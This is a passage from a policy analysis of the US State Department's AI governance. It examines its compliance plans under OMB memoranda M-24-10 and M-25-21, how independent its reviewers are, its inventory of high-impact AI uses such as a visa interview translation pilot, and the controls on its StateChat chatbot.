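On paper, the AISC could stop a use that the CDAO wanted to keep, since the plan lets "the CDAO and/or AISC" find a use non-compliant. But the AISC reports to the CDAO and to the EDAC, which the CDAO chairs, and owners terminate uses "at the direction of the CDAO". The AISC could take a disagreement with the CDAO to the EGB, which it also advises, but the plan has no procedure for such a dispute. The plan does not name the department's inspector general as a member of any of the boards.

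The yearly certification has a similar weakness. Asking owners to certify their own tools is a reasonable first step, because they know the tools best and a signature makes someone answerable. But self-certification alone is not enough, since an owner who has spent a year and a budget on a tool has an incentive to find it compliant. M-24-10 went further and required the annual human review to include an internal authority not directly involved in developing or operating the system, according to a fact sheet from HIMSS (2024), a health technology association.

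State's planned independent reviews could have met that requirement, but the plan mentions them mainly in connection with significant changes. For a tool that stays the same, the plan describes only the owner's certification and the check of the inventory entry. But a model can get worse even if nobody changes it, for example when applicants start filling in forms differently.

The AISC is probably the most independent of the three reviewers, because its members come from many bureaus and include lawyers and civil rights officials. A body inside the owner's bureau may answer to the same assistant secretary who wanted the tool. The Responsible AI Official would be a reasonable judge of a consular tool, but appears to work at the Center for Analytics and so may not be independent enough to judge tools built there.

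### How the plan compared with other agencies' plans

Wang and colleagues examined the 42 compliance plans that agencies had published by October 20, 2024, and scored them against 18 criteria drawn from OMB's template. On the topics below, State's plan is at least as complete as most:

| Topic | Share of the 42 plans | State's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Names an AI governance body | 88% | Yes, the EGB |
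| Describes how the agency collects use cases | 74% | Yes, the data call |
| Intends to consult outside experts | 62% | Yes, case by case |
| Addresses the sharing of AI code | 40% | Yes, but the process was still in development |
| Has a procedure for collecting use cases that may be exempt | 36% | Yes, though with unclear criteria |
| Reports safeguards for generative AI | 33% | Yes, human review |

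The study contrasts State's human review rule with the Social Security Administration's approach of blocking most employees from using outside generative AI services. State's rule lets more people use the technology but relies on each of them to catch its errors.

These results mostly cover the easier part of the job. Wang and colleagues caution that they measured formal compliance and could not assess whether the arrangements worked. They discuss boards, inventories, staffing and code sharing at length, but give no comparable figures on how agencies would approve or terminate risky uses. After their interviews, they also worried that following rules would become "compliance theater" and crowd out leadership on innovation. At State, the risk that innovation would crowd out controls seems at least as serious, because an office that built and promoted AI was responsible for much of the control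 procedure.

*Federal departments, agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, reported that State had not specifically addressed its biometric activities, meaning the identification of people by their faces, fingerprints or similar features. The Department of Defense had not mentioned biometrics either, while the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had written about them at length.

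The contrast with DHS is smaller than it looks, because most of the DHS language that Biometric Update quotes repeats M-24-10's own list of presumed rights-impacting uses and its advice on buying biometric systems. Repeating those passages gave DHS no additional safeguards. But DHS also pointed to a separate policy on facial recognition and face capture, and State's plan has no equivalent.

State's plan did not discuss biometrics, and M-24-10 did not require it to. But the department collects photographs and fingerprints from visa applicants. For any tool that used them to help decide who gets a visa, the plan offered only its general procedure and a promise of later guidance. Biometric Update suggests that some plans omitted biometrics mainly because agencies did not have to list every use case individually. That explanation is not very convincing, because a department can describe how it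 will test face matching without revealing where it uses it.

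## From no rights-impacting uses to three high-impact ones, 2024 to 2026

The department's 2024 inventory was due less than three months after its compliance plan. It contained 51 AI use cases, and the department marked none as rights-impacting or safety-impacting. Agencies across the government reported 2,133 use cases and marked 351 of them, about 16 percent, as one or both, according to OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*.

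Like State, the Commerce, Education and Transportation departments reported none, as did Interior, which listed 180 use cases. Veterans Affairs, which treats patients, and Justice, which investigates crimes, together accounted for more than three quarters of the federal total. But the two agencies whose work most resembled State's did report some. DHS, which controls the borders, marked 34 of its 183 use cases, and the US Agency for International Development marked 17 of 137.

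Most of the growth in State's list came from generative AI. GAO counted 31 use cases in the department's 2023 inventory, one of them generative, and 51 in the 2024 inventory, 18 of them generative.

### What M-25-21 changed

On April 3, 2025, OMB director Russell Vought replaced M-24-10 with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). He told agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" but kept much of the earlier system. Agencies still need a chief AI officer, a governance board, a yearly inventory and a compliance plan every two years. National security systems remain exempt, and a chief AI officer can still waive safeguards on the same two grounds.

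The new memorandum, M-25-21, merges the two risk categories into one, high-impact AI. The AI's output must still be a principal basis for a decision or action, with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The interests covered are nearly the same as before, but the climate and environment are no longer among them. A human decision maker does not automatically take a tool out of the category. The main differences from M-24-10 are these:

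| Topic | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for uses on the presumed list | AI controls or significantly influences the outcome | AI is a principal basis for the decision |
| Who can rebut the presumption | Only the chief AI officer | An appropriate official, who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
| Discrimination | Look for disparities between groups and mitigate them | Assess effects on civil rights and monitor for violations of law |
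| Notice of an adverse decision | Required | No separate duty |
| Choosing a human instead | Where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Human review or appeal | Required, with exceptions | Required "when appropriate" |
| Deadline for safeguards | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |

The first row matters most for State, because significant influence on visa decisions is no longer enough to trigger the presumption.

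Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution fellow, called the principal-basis standard "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Friedler told FedScoop that it would be easier to determine whether AI was part of the decision at all. Her test would be clearer, but it would also cover many more tools, such as a search engine that finds an applicant's old file, and an agency that had to assess so many might assess them all badly.

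The presumed list also changed in ways that affect consular work. It still includes risk assessments about foreign nationals seeking access to the country. Social media monitoring now appears only under law enforcement, whereas M-24-10 also listed it for decisions on access to the border and immigration services. The translation entry is now broader because it no longer excludes live interpretation when a competent interpreter is present.

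Vought kept the right to appeal but dropped agencies' separate duty to tell people that AI had contributed to a decision against them. This weakens that right, because a visa applicant who does not know about a faulty risk score cannot contest it.

The new rules also move responsibility to lower-level officials. Agencies must let trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept the risk of a use case, and Vought encourages agencies to choose officials who are accountable for its results. These officials know the work, but they also want the tool to succeed. As a check, someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the impact assessment. The official who accepts the risk must see the reviewer's comments and sign.

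Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are small, short and certified by the chief AI officer. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable and let the people involved opt in or out where possible.

By April 3, 2026, agencies had to document the practices for each high-impact use or safely stop using the AI. FedScoop reported that several agencies changed their inventories around the deadline, adding detail and, in some cases, removing the high-impact label.

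### The 2025 inventory and its three high-impact uses

State reported 60 use cases for 2025 and designated three as high-impact. These figures come from AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register rebuilt from OMB's data file. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives the same federal totals as the register.

| Inventory | State, all uses | State, in a risk category | Federal, all uses | Federal, in a risk category |
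|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 51 | 0 | 2,133 | 351 |
| 2025 | 60 | 3 | 3,611 | 445 |

The increase from 51 to 60 may understate how much the department's use of AI grew. For 2025, OMB let agencies report 20 common commercial uses collectively, including drafting documents, summarizing reports and writing code. State may have reported some of the generative tools on its 2024 list this way. But the totals also include projects in development and recently retired ones, so they do not measure the number of tools in use.

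A companion register, AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it*, identifies the three high-impact uses:

| Use case | Bureau | Supplier | Stage | Appeal process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Augmented Declassification Review | Administration | Deloitte | Deployed | Established |
| Live Consular AI Language Augmentation, Visa Interview Pilot | Consular Affairs | Microsoft | Pilot | Not stated |
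| Electronic Health Record AI Enhancements | Diplomatic Technology | Palantir | Deployed | Not applicable |

Declassification review is one of only 16 high-impact uses across the government for which an agency reported an established appeal process. M-25-21 lets agencies adapt an existing process, and the department may be relying on the appeals already open to people who request records. Those appeals would help a historian who was wrongly denied a cable, but they would not catch a secret that the model wrongly marked for release, because nobody outside would know to object.

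**The visa interview pilot**, judging by its name, provides live language support while a consular officer questions an applicant. The department had good reason to consider it high-impact, since the officer bases the decision on words the software supplies. If an applicant says she will stay with her brother for a month and the software renders this as "move in with my brother", the officer may conclude that she intends to immigrate. The missing answer on appeals does not breach the reporting rules, because OMB required details of safeguards only for fully deployed high-impact uses.

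The health record enhancements probably belong to the presumed category for diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment, but the title does not show what the AI does. "Not applicable" is a reasonable answer on appeals if the AI only tidies notes, but it is much harder to defend if the AI helps decide on a patient's treatment or fitness for a post abroad.

The companion register lists no other safeguards for the three uses. Across the government, agencies left each safeguard question, including whether they had tested the system before deployment, blank for about 71 percent of high-impact uses. AI Analytics cautions that a blank does not mean "no". Some blanks concern pilots, and agencies first published these inventories about two months before the safeguards were due.

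DHS's list of high-impact uses also includes a facial recognition report from the State Department's Consular Consolidated Database. DHS lists the use as deployed and names "Department of State" as the supplier. State's own high-impact list has no facial recognition entry. The two lists may still be consistent, because inventories count uses rather than systems, and DHS may rely on the matches for different decisions. But a person whom the system misidentifies would have to look in DHS's inventory, not State's, to find it labeled high-impact.

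Agencies could also report that a use fell into a category presumed to be high-impact but was not actually high-impact, and they did so 110 times. AI Analytics does not break this figure down by agency, so it does not show whether any of these uses were State's.

Some of the department's entries soon became outdated. Government Executive found 25 use cases that used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, most of them at State and the Department of Health and Human Services. After Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the administration ordered agencies to stop using the company's software. Replacing the model behind a tool can invalidate earlier tests, even if the tool's name and purpose stay the same.

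### Why the count rose from zero to three

At least one of the three high-impact uses probably reflects a new label rather than a new system. Graviss (2023) told senators that the department was already using its declassification model, more than a year before the 2024 inventory. The 2025 entry may describe a later version, but the department was clearly using AI for declassification when it reported no safety-impacting uses.

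The change in definition is one possible explanation. Under M-24-10, the test was whether AI could significantly affect the *safety* of strategic assets, including classified information. Under M-25-21, the test is whether AI has a legal, material, binding or significant *effect* on them. Releasing a harmless 25-year-old cable may not endanger anything, but it changes the legal status of the information. The department could therefore have answered "no" in 2024 and "yes" in 2025 in good faith. It could also have overlooked the use in 2024 or judged it too leniently. It has not published an explanation.

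The register lists no start date or earlier classification for the other two uses. The visa tool may be new, since it was still a pilot. The broader translation entry would have made the high-impact label more likely. The health record tool may be new or an existing system with a new label. The rise from zero to three therefore does not show that the department had begun using AI for riskier work.

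### A new chief, a new bureau and a second compliance plan

The people and offices responsible for these judgments also changed. Graviss left two months before OMB issued M-25-21, and Amy Ritualo held his post on an acting basis when the department released its generative AI playbook in July 2026.

The Center for Analytics had also moved into the Bureau of Diplomatic Technology. This makes some practical sense because the center builds software and the bureau runs the networks and security that the software needs. But the two could previously check each other as separate offices. If the 2024 rule that both must approve an AI product still applies, both approvals now come from the same bureau.

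The AI Steering Committee has a similar problem, because both of its co-chairs under the 2024 plan now appear to belong to Diplomatic Technology, the bureau that reported the high-impact health record tool. M-25-21 permits a reviewer from the same bureau as long as that person did not help develop the tool, but a reviewer from Consular Affairs or the Office of the Legal Adviser would be more independent.

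The department published its compliance plan for M-25-21 on September 30, 2025, the day it was due. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) examined about 20 agency plans and found that none explicitly reported approving a waiver.

### StateChat and the 2026 playbook

StateChat, the department's in-house chatbot, went into use in 2024 and had more than 62,000 users by June 2026. The *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026), a guide for other agencies, describes how the department built and governed the tool. The version in StratML, a collection of machine-readable government plans, was compiled with ChatGPT, so its wording may differ from the department's.

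The playbook describes several controls. The department authorized the system under FISMA High, the strictest tier of federal information security requirements for unclassified systems. It also conducted a privacy impact assessment and set rules for keeping AI-generated records. Independent staff tested the system's functions and safeguards, and a team from the Bureau of Diplomatic Security tested its resistance to attacks. According to ExecutiveGov, the security authorization took a year, and the department tried the chatbot with 150 people and then with 8,000 before its full launch.

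These controls suit a general-purpose chatbot that handles sensitive but unclassified information, but they apply mainly to the platform, while M-25-21 applies to each use. A secure chatbot poses little risk to anyone's rights when it drafts a speech but could do real harm if an officer asked it which visa applicants seemed untrustworthy. Security testing would not show whether its answers were fair.

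The Center for Analytics developed technology and policy in parallel, through what it calls the campaign model. Teams of users, developers and policy staff worked on short projects and adapted the rules as problems emerged. This helps because rules written before anyone has used a tool often address the wrong problems. But early users may work with AI before the department has settled how to control it, which is tolerable when the AI summarizes a meeting but not when it is used to refuse a visa.

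The platform also supports more than 120 "builder projects". That is twice the number of use cases in the 2025 inventory, but the playbook appeared six months later and a builder project may not be a separate AI use case. Some of the projects are crisis-management tools for "urgent and life-threatening situations", yet none of the three high-impact uses has a title that suggests crisis management. Such a tool probably needs the high-impact label if officials rely on it to decide whom to evacuate first, but it may not if it only collects reports for an official to read.

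ExecutiveGov also describes a "StateChat impact assessment", which was a user survey rather than the kind of risk assessment that M-25-21 requires. The department ran the survey in August and September 2025 and received 2,706 usable responses. Ninety percent of regular users reported saving time, though people who like a tool may be more willing to answer questions about it. The survey measured whether employees found the chatbot useful. It could not show whether StateChat's answers were accurate or whether its mistakes had harmed anyone outside the department.

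### Would the promotion panels count as high-impact?

The department's June 2025 plan to use StateChat to help pick members of promotion panels is a good test of the new definition. A department spokesperson told Reuters reporters Satter and Pamuk that the evaluations themselves "will not be done by AI". CDO Magazine's *State Department Taps AI Chatbot to Help Form Foreign Service Selection Board* (2025) added that StateChat would identify officers by skill code and grade, to make selection less biased.

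The department had a reason to change its process because GAO found in November 2024 that it did not fully document how it chose panel members. GAO also found a shortage of panel members from historically disadvantaged ethnic groups and of members with disabilities.

The answer depends partly on what StateChat does. Suppose 400 officers have the right grade and skill code, and a panel needs eight members. If StateChat only lists the 400, it acts as a database filter, and a human still chooses the eight. If it names eight officers and the staff accept them, its output is a principal basis for deciding who serves.

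The second version is arguably high-impact because the list of uses presumed to be high-impact covers decisions about the terms or conditions of federal employment, including promotion and the "reassignment of workers to new tasks or teams". Serving on a panel is a new task, and the choice of members can also affect the careers of everyone the panel reviews.

The argument against classifying this use as high-impact is that a temporary panel assignment barely changes an officer's terms of employment. M-25-21 requires the AI's output to be a principal basis for a decision that has a significant effect. StateChat may largely determine who serves on a panel, but the significant effect comes later, when the panel decides who advances.

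On balance, the filter should not count as high-impact. If StateChat chooses the eight members, that use should be presumed high-impact, and the department should have to explain in writing any decision that it is not. This would be a modest burden and would address GAO's complaint about documentation. A chatbot may not give the same eight names twice, so the department would also need to record its instructions to StateChat and the answer to show later how it formed a panel.

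The panel use is not among the department's three high-impact entries. The department may have dropped the plan, included it in a general StateChat entry or concluded that the use did not meet the definition of high-impact.

An AI tool that flagged visa holders for revocation would be a stronger candidate for high-impact status. Revocation has a direct legal effect on a particular person, and the presumed list includes risk assessments related to foreign nationals' "travel approval status". The department could argue that the flag was not a principal basis for the decision if an officer examined each case afresh. But officers would examine only the people the software flagged, so it would still determine who risked losing a visa. None of the three high-impact entries appears to describe such a tool.
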